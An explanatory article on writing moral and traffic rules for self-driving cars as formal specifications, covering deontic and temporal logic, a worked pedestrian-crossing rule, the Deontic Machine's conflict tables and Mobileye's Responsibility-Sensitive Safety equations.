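# Writing moral rules for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems as formal specifications

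## From a moral sentence to a rule that software can check

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones move among people with no human operator choosing each action. Most people have views on how such machines should behave, such as that a car should not edge towards a child at the kerb or hold up an ambulance. For more than a decade, engineers, logicians and philosophers have tried to write these views as formal specifications, which state required behaviour in a language with exact syntax and meaning so that a computer can check them. Turning an everyday sentence into a specification is called formalisation.

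Much of this work concerns moral constraints, which are limits on how a system may pursue its task, set for moral reasons and distinct from the task itself. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose mission is to drive from one city to another. A rule against harming pedestrians only rules out some ways of making the trip. A car could obey that rule by never leaving the garage, so a usable constraint must still allow the system to complete its task. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) makes the same point with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. A car that followed this law literally might never shift into gear, because entering traffic always carries some risk.

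The best-known moral puzzle about self-driving cars is the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the car version, the software must choose whom to hit.

The puzzle does capture something real. As Goodall observes, a human driver decides how to crash in the moment, whereas a programmer settles the car's response months or years ahead. In an example that Goodall adapts from an earlier author, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. A simple program would score each trajectory X (a path through space and time that the vehicle could follow) by adding up its possible outcomes x, each with its severity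 s multiplied by its probability P:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Estimating the probabilities is the harder engineering problem. The moral difficulty is in defining s, which has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

Much of the field now works on ordinary driving instead. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that choosing whose death to avoid is the most important problem, and ask how to ensure that a machine does the right thing once society has settled what that is. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that sensors classify objects too unreliably to support fine calculations about who would survive. They also note that milder conflicts, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, are far more common than fatal dilemmas. Every street carries some risk, which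 is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has an open case on a driverless Waymo car that struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. Cases like this raise questions about speed, distance and attention that a trolley problem leaves out.

### Where a rule can enter the driving software

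Driving software traditionally has four parts. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. The planner chooses what the vehicle does, often by comparing many trajectories. Control turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The conference series AI Engineer lists the first three parts in its account of a 2025 talk on the robotaxi company Waymo.

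These parts are becoming less separate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many small modules to a few large models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a Waymo executive's warning about competitors' growing reliance on "end-to-end" systems, in which one model goes from sensor data straight to driving commands. To check a rule about pedestrians, the software must at some point represent a pedestrian as an explicit item with a position and a speed, which a pure end-to-end system may never do.

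Where the planner is accessible, engineers can build a moral constraint into it as a hard limit. The planner then discards every trajectory that would hit a pedestrian, however quick or smooth the ride. Alternatively, they can put the rule into the planner's cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a penalty so that the planner can pick the cheapest. Gerdes and Thornton start from a cost with no moral content at all:

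J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e is the car's distance from its desired path at each moment and δ is the steering angle. Raising the weight C₂ gives gentler steering and lets the car drift further from its path. An engineer could add a third term that grows as the car gets closer to a pedestrian, but comfort or speed could in principle outweigh it. Weighting a collision a million times more heavily than a jerk of the wheel does not really help, because such lopsided weights can make the mathematics unstable and the car's commands erratic. Gerdes and Thornton therefore prefer a constraint for collisions.

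But too many hard limits can leave the planner with no permitted move. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane, and a car that treats both lane boundaries as hard limits stops behind it and stays there. They address this with soft constraints, which the planner normally obeys but can break, at a very high penalty, when no trajectory satisfies every rule. With soft lane boundaries, the simulated car passes the obstacle when no traffic is coming the other way.

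A separate checker inspects the planner's output without changing the planner. Waymo's cars have one on board, a validation layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law and blocks the ones that fail. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is unclear how much of it could be proved correct. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys many simpler monitors, which evaluate a written formula against the plan and, if the plan breaks the rule, reject it or call in a safety system. With either kind of checker, the car needs a safe fallback for when a plan is rejected.

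Finally, people can test the behaviour afterwards, from recordings, simulations or incident reports. For example, Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the US road safety regulator is investigating whether a 2025 software recall worked. Such a test needs no access to the planner's code, but it comes after the cars have been on the road.

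### Two logics for writing rules

Whichever of these places a rule goes, someone has to write it down exactly. Temporal logic is a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, use one of the simplest versions to check planned manoeuvres against traffic rules. It treats a drive as a sequence of moments, at each of which a basic statement such as "the car is on the crossing" is either true or false. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Let w stand for "a pedestrian is about to cross", e for "the car is on the crossing" and c for "the crossing is clear". Then

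□(w → (¬e U c))

reads: at every moment, if a pedestrian is about to cross, the car stays off the crossing until the crossing is clear. The formula is stricter than the English. On the standard definition of "until", c has to come true at some point, so a pedestrian who dithers at the kerb for ever makes the formula false whatever the car does.

Deontic logic is a logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The philosopher Georg von Wright established it as a formal system in 1951. Its basic formula is O(s), "it ought to be the case that s", where s might be "the car stops at the stop sign". O(¬s) means that stopping is forbidden, and stopping is permitted when it is not forbidden. Shea-Blymyer stresses that a car with failed brakes can break an obligation that still applies to it, which is why "always" cannot replace "ought".

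Once the rule is a formula, engineers can make two different checks. Verification checks whether the software meets the specification. One common method is model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a system model for one that breaks the specification. The other check, validation, is checking that the specification describes what people want. If an engineer defines w as "a pedestrian is already on the road surface", a planner could pass verification and still drive past everyone waiting at the kerb.

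### Giving way to a pedestrian who is about to cross

Human drivers manage with the sentence "give way to a pedestrian who is about to cross". Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024)
discuss almost the same example in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, where a car nears a marked crossing as someone tries to cross. They argue that developers cannot specify the car's behaviour without making assumptions and trade-offs. For example, passengers might expect the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early out of respect for their right of way.

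"About to cross" describes an intention, but a sensor measures only positions and movements. German traffic law protects people who "recognisably" want to use a crossing. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), a German paper on formal behaviour rules, assumes that anyone in the crossing's approach zone wants to cross. According to the paper, court rulings could refine or refute this assumption. Software can easily check whether someone is in the zone, but the rule also stops the car for somebody waiting there for a friend and misses a runner who is still outside it.

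According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo's cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent" such as forward motion, along with the speed and proximity of other vehicles. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested this by taking one step into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and pausing. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen cars were recorded going past him. Fowler objects that California law protects anyone in the crosswalk. If he reads the law correctly, his intent should not have mattered once he stepped onto the road, and the software was applying a different rule from the legal one.

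A rule that applies "if a pedestrian is about to cross" needs a threshold for how sure the software must be, because prediction gives a probability. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and failing to give way to someone who does step out counts as a loss of h. Stopping then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of crossing exceeds 1/(1 + h). The car should stop above 1% if h is 99, and above 10% if h is 9. Whoever picks the threshold is deciding how much delay to passengers a pedestrian's safety is worth. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, avoids a single cut-off by letting the car's acceleration depend on the estimated probability that the pedestrian will cross, and tested the method on a real vehicle on a closed course.

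"Give way" then needs metres and seconds. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), which formalises part of the UK Highway Code, reads it as "decelerate or stop", which still leaves open how hard and how early. A car at speed v with reaction time t and braking rate a needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. With half a second to react and firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, that comes to about 31 metres at 50 km/h and 13 metres at 30 km/h. Emergency braking at twice that rate cuts the first figure to 19 metres. So if someone turns towards the road when the car is 25 metres away at 50 km/h, the car can stop for them only if its designers allow it to brake harder than 4. The choice of a maximum braking rate settles which pedestrians the car will stop for.

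When a parked van hides the kerb, the same equation gives the car's maximum safe speed from the distance it can see. If the car can see a pedestrian only from 13 metres away, it can travel at about 30 km/h at most and still stop in time by braking firmly. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) ties the approach speed to the amount of uncertainty on the road. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) derives a changing speed limit for passing parked vehicles and links such design choices to the risk that the car imposes on pedestrians.

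A rule for giving way must also define when the car may move again. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a man describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. If the rule only requires an empty path ahead, the car complied. A rule that required a metre of clearance, or required the pedestrian to reach the kerb, would have made the car wait longer.

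The rule also has to be defeasible, which means that it holds by default but gives way to stated exceptions, such as a police officer waving the car through. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates Virginia's traffic code into temporal logic, handles a similar exception in the duty to pull over for emergency vehicles, which lapses when an officer directs otherwise. In its evaluation, the system captured the necessary temporal meaning of 83.9% of the sections tested. But its formula for this duty only requires the car to pull over "eventually", so a car that did so after the ambulance had gone by would satisfy it. Other exceptions are morally disputable. Waymo told Fowler that a car might not stop if the vehicles beside it do not yield. That may keep a pedestrian from walking out in front of a moving car in the next lane, or it may just copy other drivers' bad behavior.

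Stopping can also endanger someone behind. Goodall describes a car that is stationary in a queue as a distracted truck driver approaches from the rear, a collision that the car's software cannot prevent. A specification for the crossing could ignore following traffic and leave the driver behind responsible for keeping a distance. It could instead cap the braking rate, or compare the risk to the pedestrian with the risk from behind. A pedestrian is a vulnerable road user, without a vehicle's protection, and Gerdes and Thornton give the highest priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The conflict often disappears if the car slows down earlier and more gently, which is a reason to write the rule for the whole approach and not just the last few metres.

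With some invented but plausible values, the sentence now looks like this:

□((near ∧ p ≥ 0.1 ∧ can_stop ∧ ¬officer) → (¬e U (c ∨ still)))

The rule applies when a person is within a metre of a marked crossing and is at least 10% likely to cross, the car can stop short of the crossing by braking at 4 metres per second squared or less, and no officer is waving it on. The car must then stay off the crossing until the crossing is clear or the person has stood still for five seconds. The five-second limit prevents the car from waiting indefinitely for a pedestrian who can't decide whether to cross.

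A model checker could verify a planner against this formula, but validation would reveal a loophole in the formula itself. At 50 km/h and 40 metres from the crossing, the car can stop, so it must. At 70 km/h it would need 57 metres, so can_stop is false and the rule does not apply. Driving too fast therefore exempts the car from having to stop, unless a separate rule limits its approach speed. Salem and colleagues worked through two scenarios under German law and found that making assumptions explicit helped to find and treat such gaps.

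The readers of such a rule differ as well. Charisi and colleagues distinguish designers, who need to see where problems remain, from users, who need to know what to expect of the machine, and from regulators and insurers, who have to certify it or assign liability. A proof that satisfies an engineer may be of no use to an accident investigator. For any attempt to make a moral rule exact, then, it is worth asking:

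- What did the formal version have to decide that the informal sentence left open?
- What did anyone then prove or test?
- Who could use the result, among the people who have to build the system or judge it?

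## A proposal for a formal ethics of self-driving cars

Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz, logicians at the John Paul II Catholic University of Lublin in Poland, want car designers to express their software's values in the language of logic. They wrote *Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars* with Michael Musielewicz for DEON, a biennial conference on deontic logic (Kulicki, Trypuz and Musielewicz, 2018). A year later, *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* presented a formal model called the "Deontic Machine" (Kulicki and Trypuz, 2019).

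The programme's argument for formalisation does not depend on any view about whom a car should protect first. It runs roughly like this:

1. Sometimes a car cannot avoid all harm, and its software then puts some values ahead of others, whether or not anyone intended this.
2. Designers should make clear which ranking of values they have built in.
3. Logic can state such a ranking, and the situations it applies to, more clearly than ordinary prose or program code.
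4. Once the ranking is clear, buyers, other road users and regulators can accept or reject it.
5. Formalisation therefore helps public debate, and it gives engineers a clearer specification.

The premise that designers should disclose their ranking is a moral claim. The other premises are at least partly empirical, and Kulicki's project treats the usefulness of logical modelling as a hypothesis.

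Drechsler and Lüth (2019) give some support to the idea that all software embodies values, arguing in *Code is Ethics* that the ethics of a program's decisions are those of its developers, who often encode them without noticing. Samantha McDonald's slides on *Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars* quote a similar warning from US federal policy, that a car's programming "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences". But a decision rule need not amount to a ranking of values. A model trained on human driving might favour the cyclist over the passenger in one scene and do the reverse in a nearly identical one. Engineers could test for this by running the car through many simulated conflicts and checking whether any single order of values fits all its choices. If none does, the designers would have to build a ranking in before they could disclose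 one.

*Embedded ethics*, a study of how machines might judge ethical dilemmas, claims that formal work helps people identify and locate subjective choices but does not remove them. For example, anyone who thinks the 10% threshold in the pedestrian-crossing rule is too high can point to the number. *Some Technical Challenges in Designing an Artificial Moral Agent* is less hopeful, and argues that moral conflicts and priorities among norms raise serious difficulties for any logical formalism.

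The argument assumes that members of the public could understand a formal ranking well enough to reject it, which experiments would need to test. It also assumes that the car follows the published ranking. A company could publish an admirable ranking while its planner did something else, so regulators would need to verify the car's behaviour as well as require disclosure.

### From road categories to a dilemma

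A logical rule about driving needs a vocabulary, which logicians call an ontology. In *Ontology of autonomous driving*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek define an ontology as a logical model that specifies what terms mean. Theirs covers the terms of SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. A vocabulary for ethical rules would need categories of roads and places (such as junctions and two-way lanes), objects (such as cars, cyclists and kerbs) and actions.

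Actions are the hardest of these to classify, because one movement can fall under several descriptions. Kulicki and Trypuz discussed this in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Roy, Tamminga and Willer, 2016), an earlier DEON volume. Their example is Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother against the orders of King Creon. The burial has no moral status as a bodily movement, but it does when described as "defying the king" or "obeying the gods". Likewise, "steer left by ten degrees" is neither right nor wrong until someone describes it as crossing a solid line or going around a fallen cyclist.

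With the vocabulary in place, a designer can write if-then rules. McDonald gives the example of a collision warning on a two-way lane, where the car should move to the left and give way to oncoming traffic. As a formula, this might read:

TwoWayLane(r) ∧ On(car, r) ∧ CollisionWarning(car) → MoveLeft(car) ∧ GiveWay(car)

The rule makes sense where people drive on the left. In Germany or the United States, the same instruction would steer the car towards oncoming traffic. So either the category "two-way lane" has to specify which side people drive on, or the action has to be "move to the near side".

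Moral constraints can take the same form:

Available(a) ∧ HitsPerson(a) → Forbidden(a)

Suppose a child runs into a narrow road, too close for the car to stop. Braking in a straight line would hit the child, swerving one way would hit a cyclist, and swerving the other way would hit someone on the pavement. The rule correctly forbids all three actions, so it doesn't help the planner choose between them. Like the over-constrained car that stops behind an obstacle, this car has no permitted move.

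Standard deontic logic handles conflicts even worse. In that system, something and its opposite cannot both be obligatory. Two clashing obligations therefore produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The car would then be obliged to sound its horn, accelerate and do anything else that the language can express. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, call this a normative explosion.

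A stronger logic must therefore be able to represent a conflict without exploding. It also needs some way of comparing forbidden actions. Kulicki's project proposed to combine deontic logic with several other tools:

- Preference modelling would let a designer state that one forbidden action is less bad than another.
- Defeasible rules would let a prohibition lapse when an exception applies.
- Formal argumentation would keep a record of why one norm prevailed.
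- Elements of game theory could deal with other drivers, who react to what the car does.

The Deontic Machine mainly addresses the conflicts themselves. Other researchers have built planners around ranked rules.

### Ross's duties and the Deontic Machine

*Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* describes the machine as inspired by the moral philosophy of W. D. Ross and by multi-valued deontic logic.

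Ross, a British philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, which cannot be reduced to a single principle such as producing the most good. They include duties to keep promises, to make up for harm they have done, to help others and not to injure them. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial reason should break the promise if doing so would let them help accident victims. The promise still has moral weight, and the person may owe the friend an apology or other amends.

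Ross thought that avoiding injury to others generally outweighs helping them, but he gave no formula for weighing duties against each other and left that to judgement in the particular case. A program can work out what each duty requires taken separately, but it needs an exact procedure in place of Ross's judgement to reach an overall verdict.

Multi-valued deontic logic offers such a procedure. It gives each action one of three values: obligatory (o), forbidden (f) or neutral (n). Statements about actions, such as "rolling forward is forbidden", are still either true or false, as in ordinary logic. The idea is older than self-driving cars. Kulicki and Trypuz, in *Doing the right things*, trace it to the logicians Jerzy Kalinowski and M. Fisher.

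The logic that Kulicki and Trypuz developed in 2016 reaches a verdict in three steps:

1. List the actions available to the agent.
2. For each source of norms, such as the law or a moral duty, give every action a value.
3. Merge the values of each action into one, using a fixed table.

Most of the table is uncontroversial. Merging two obligations gives an obligation, and an obligation or a prohibition stays the same when merged with a neutral value. The difficult entry is for an action that is obligatory under one source and forbidden under another.

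Kulicki and Trypuz implemented the 2019 model in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. Prolog suits this kind of logic well because a programmer can write the merging table as a list of facts such as merge(o, f, f), which means that an obligation and a prohibition together make a prohibition. Editing a line or two may be enough to change how the model handles moral conflicts. This makes the approach attractive for public debate, because people could see the disputed choice in one place.

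Kulicki and Trypuz present their tools as a way to control or assess a self-driving car's behaviour. A controller must select one action within a fraction of a second, whereas an assessor can judge afterwards whether the car's action was acceptable. The 2016 logic is better suited to assessment. Kulicki and Trypuz accept that no logical system can determine what the agent should do in a genuine dilemma, though such a system can still yield a consistent verdict on what the agent did.

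### An ambulance at a red light

Suppose a self-driving car is first in the queue at a red light when an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind. The cross traffic has stopped, and the car can let the ambulance through only by rolling forward over the stop line. The local traffic code has no exception for this, so under the code rolling forward is forbidden and staying put is obligatory. The duty to help the patient makes rolling forward obligatory and staying put forbidden.

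The 2016 chapter offers three ways to merge these values, which Glavaničová and Pascucci call pessimistic, optimistic and neutral. They add a fourth, which they call realistic.

| Treatment | Rolling forward | Staying put |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Realistic, neither source preferred | Obligatory and forbidden | Obligatory and forbidden |
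| Realistic, duty to the patient preferred | Obligatory | Forbidden |

On the pessimistic treatment, a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the car does wrong whatever it does. Kulicki and Trypuz think this brings out the tragic side of a dilemma. But a planner that discards forbidden actions would have no permitted action left, so the car would probably stay where it was and the ambulance would wait. In practice, the traffic code would take priority over the patient, although nobody had decided that it should.

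The optimistic table differs from the pessimistic one only in the disputed entry, where the obligation now takes precedence. The car has done something right whichever norm it follows, and following one is enough. This is more lenient toward an agent that could not have satisfied both. It is also convenient for a manufacturer, who could defend either action by pointing to the norm the car obeyed.

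Under the neutral treatment, the two norms cancel out, and the car may do either. Kulicki and Trypuz say that any blame for such a situation lies with the people who issued the norms.

None of these treatments directs the car to let the ambulance through, though most people would surely want that when the junction is clear, because the values carry no weights. Rolling a metre over a stop line is "forbidden" in the same sense as hitting a child, and returning a library book is "obligatory" in the same sense as saving a life. Each option at the red light is obligatory under one norm and forbidden under the other, so a table based only on these values must treat the two options alike. Ross's theory was meant to capture the missing difference in weight. Kulicki and Trypuz do note that preferences among norms can settle many everyday conflicts, and they reserve their tables for those that remain.

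Merging the values for rolling forward and then flipping the result can give the wrong value for staying put. A programmer might take this shortcut because the two actions have opposite values under each norm. On the pessimistic treatment, the shortcut makes staying put obligatory, because rolling forward comes out forbidden and the opposite of forbidden is obligatory. Merging the two values for staying put directly makes it forbidden. A footnote in the 2016 chapter points out that the two calculations differ, but a programmer working from the tables alone could easily miss this.

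The neutral treatment, in which an obligation and a prohibition merge into "neutral", raises another technical problem. It needs more than three values, because with only three the verdict would depend on the order in which the software read its rules. Suppose a police officer also waves the car forward, which adds a second obligation. If the software merges the two obligations first and then adds the prohibition, the result is "neutral". If it first merges the prohibition with one of the obligations, it gets "neutral", and adding the other obligation turns this into "obligatory".

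Kulicki and Trypuz avoid this with a fourth value, "conflicting" (c), adapted from a logic by Nuel Belnap. Once an action is conflicting, no further norm can change its value, and it counts as neutral in the final verdict. The order of the rules therefore no longer matters, but the police officer's signal cannot resolve the conflict.

The 2016 chapter contains proofs that the pessimistic and optimistic systems are sound and complete, meaning that the formulas derivable from the axioms are exactly those that the tables make true in every case. For the neutral system, Kulicki and Trypuz wrote that the proof was analogous and left it out. Glavaničová and Pascucci report that one of that system's axioms is invalid, though easy to correct. The axiom lists the ways in which a merged action can become conflicting. It includes the case where the first value is obligatory and the second forbidden,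 but omits the reverse. For the car at the red light, the axiom would hold or fail depending on which norm came first. The error did little harm in a conference paper, but it is a good argument for having a computer check such proofs before anyone relies on them in a vehicle. Even a correct proof would cover only the logic, not whether the table is morally acceptable or whether the car follows it.

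Glavaničová and Pascucci also object to treating conflicting obligations as neutral. Deciding whether to take a walk in the centre of Bayreuth is a neutral choice, but deciding which promise to keep after agreeing to meet friends in the centre and a supervisor at the university, both at three o'clock, is not. If the logic labels both choices neutral, nothing prompts anyone to prevent the conflict from happening again. Similarly, they argue that an engineer who finds in testing that a car's program produces incompatible instructions for the same scenario should first report the inconsistency, even if nobody yet knows how to resolve it.

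Their realistic treatment therefore labels each value with its source and lets designers state that one source takes precedence over another. If the duty to the patient takes precedence over the traffic code, rolling forward is obligatory and staying put is forbidden. If neither source takes precedence, each action is both obligatory and forbidden. The logic allows this result without letting every other statement follow from it.

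Whether a ranking of sources can resolve a conflict depends on what counts as one source. Real traffic codes often contain both a duty to stop at red lights and a duty to make way for ambulances. If the two duties belong to the same source, the ranking cannot decide between them, and someone has to revise the code or rank its individual rules. Glavaničová and Pascucci treat the familiar choice between harming passengers and harming pedestrians as a conflict within a single source, so their method does not resolve it either.

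The realistic merging table also adopts the value of whichever source takes precedence, even if that value is only "neutral". If a designer ranked "protect life" above the traffic code, every traffic rule would therefore lapse wherever life was not at stake. For example, running a red light at an empty junction at night would endanger nobody, so its value under "protect life" would be neutral. The merged value would then be neutral too, and the car would be allowed to run the light. A designer could prevent this side effect by applying the ranking only when one source requires an action and the other forbids it.

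### Who supplies the ranking?

McDonald objects that the proposal for a formal ethics gives no priority ranking. A designer deciding whether a car should protect the passenger or the pedestrian might reasonably be disappointed, because the proposal shows how to write down either answer but not which to choose.

In this project, Kulicki asks designers to state their ranking clearly, so that the public can decide whether to accept it. Kulicki acknowledges that people hold different views on such cases and does not claim to have the only right answer.

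The reply has some force, because even a short ranking in prose can be very unclear. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* cites a 2016 magazine article whose title states that self-driving Mercedes-Benzes "will prioritize occupant safety over pedestrians". Whether or not this described the company's policy correctly, it could mean at least two things. The car might protect its occupants only when the harm to each side would be equally serious, or it might run someone over to spare a passenger a bruise. Hardly anyone would tolerate the second policy, though many people might tolerate the first. A logician would have to ask which was meant before formalising the sentence, and asking would improve the debate even if the logician had no opinion on the answer.

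It is a weaker reply on behalf of engineers, because a planner needs a complete ranking, or at least a default for cases the ranking does not cover. The ambulance example shows how quickly a system with neither reaches a verdict that is useless for driving. Clear notation can help a company see that it has a decision to make, but someone still has to make that decision.

One of the three collaborators has since favoured a different ethical approach. In *On the Application of Norms within Driverless Cars*, Musielewicz (2019) finds shortcomings in other proposed methods and adopts a target-centred virtue ethics. On this theory, an act is right if it achieves the aim of the relevant virtue. Benevolence, for example, aims at the good of others. It is harder to see how a designer would turn this theory into a merging table.

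This kind of logic may be most useful to people who examine a car's behaviour after something has gone wrong. In *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation*, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021) propose questions to ask after an accident to establish which parts of a framework need revision and how far the software's developers are responsible. If the car at the red light had blocked the ambulance, and its log marked both options as conflicting, investigators would know to look at the norms it was given. They could not learn this from a log that marked both options as neutral, because the log would look the same if nothing had been at stake.

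## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the duty of care as equations

The Deontic Machine labels actions as obligatory or forbidden, but it does not represent distances or speeds. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, started from those quantities. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. A car that follows RSS should never be to blame for a crash, though it may still be in one.

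The model formalises the duty of care, a principle of tort law under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms and on court rulings about past accidents. Intel (2019), Mobileye's parent company, called the drivers' version of this duty a social contract, and complained that it has no specific definitions and is nearly impossible to enforce. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce it to five rules:

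1. Stay far enough back not to run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in on others dangerously.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines safety in terms of blame because no car can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The framework is also meant as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. To show on the road that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

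A proof could avoid this if the formal rules are the right ones. The model therefore has to meet three requirements: its verdicts should agree with human judgement, the car should still drive usefully, and engineers should be able to verify that the car complies.

### The safe following distance

The formula for the first rule is based on a worst case. Two cars are driving in the same lane when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes some time to respond, may be speeding up during that time, and then brakes at a rate its designers guarantee. The distance between the cars is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one.

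Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_r the braking that the rear car guarantees and b_f the hardest braking it expects from the front car. During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ. Braking to a stop then takes the speed squared over twice the braking rate, as at the pedestrian crossing. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, which gives the rear car extra room. The safe distance is therefore

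d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero, if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 metres and the safe distance to 22.0. The table gives a few more cases at the same speed and acceleration. The response time of 0.3 seconds is a sample value from Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model for logicians.

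| Response time | Rear braking | Front braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | Stops dead | 65.4 m |

The equation is school mechanics that hardly anyone would dispute, so the moral choices are in the numbers that go into it. A company that assumes its cars will brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4 gets shorter gaps and more cars on the road, but its passengers face harsher emergency stops and the drivers behind get less warning. It also takes a bigger risk that a car can't brake as hard as assumed. If the road is wet and a car following at 22 metres manages only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 44 km/h.

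The front car's assumed braking rate involves a similar choice. A high value covers more of what other drivers might do, but makes the car drive very defensively. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what road users may assume about each other. They could differ between robots and humans, and between dry roads and ice.

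Hasuo points out a restriction that is easy to miss: the proof behind the formula works only if b_r is smaller than b_f. For example, a car with near-instant reactions that brakes at 10 m/s² might be driving at 20 m/s behind a car that is doing 18 m/s and brakes at only 5 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the rear car is faster at first, so it gets 0.4 metres closer before its speed drops below the front car's. An engineer who entered the true figures for both cars could therefore get an unsafe answer.

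### Dangerous situations and blame

The model uses a similar worst case for sideways movement. Both cars drift towards each other during the response time, then stop drifting, and must still end up a small margin apart. A situation is dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise, which is fine as long as neither drifts over.

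The "proper response" to a dangerous situation depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after the response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b_f. If it was the sideways distance, each car must stop moving towards the other. A road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make its proper response.

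Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame better than the rule that whoever hits from behind is at fault. Suppose a car swerves into another car's lane ten metres ahead of it and is hit from behind. The lengthwise distance was already too short while the cars were in separate lanes, so the danger began when the sideways distance also became unsafe. The swerving car is to blame because it should have stopped moving sideways then.

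Under the fifth rule, the other car must also brake or steer to avoid a collision if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. Likewise, a green light gives a car priority but does not entitle it to drive into someone stuck in the junction.

The argument that a rear car with proper responses never hits the car in front is a proof by induction:

1. When the car sets off, the distance is safe.
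2. No crash can happen while the distance is safe. Before any crash there must be a moment at which it becomes unsafe.
3. At that moment the car still has just enough room for its response time and its braking, because that is how the formula defines the safe distance. If it responds properly, it does not hit the car in front.
4. The response ends when the distance is safe again or when the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the distance is safe, so the argument starts again from step 1.

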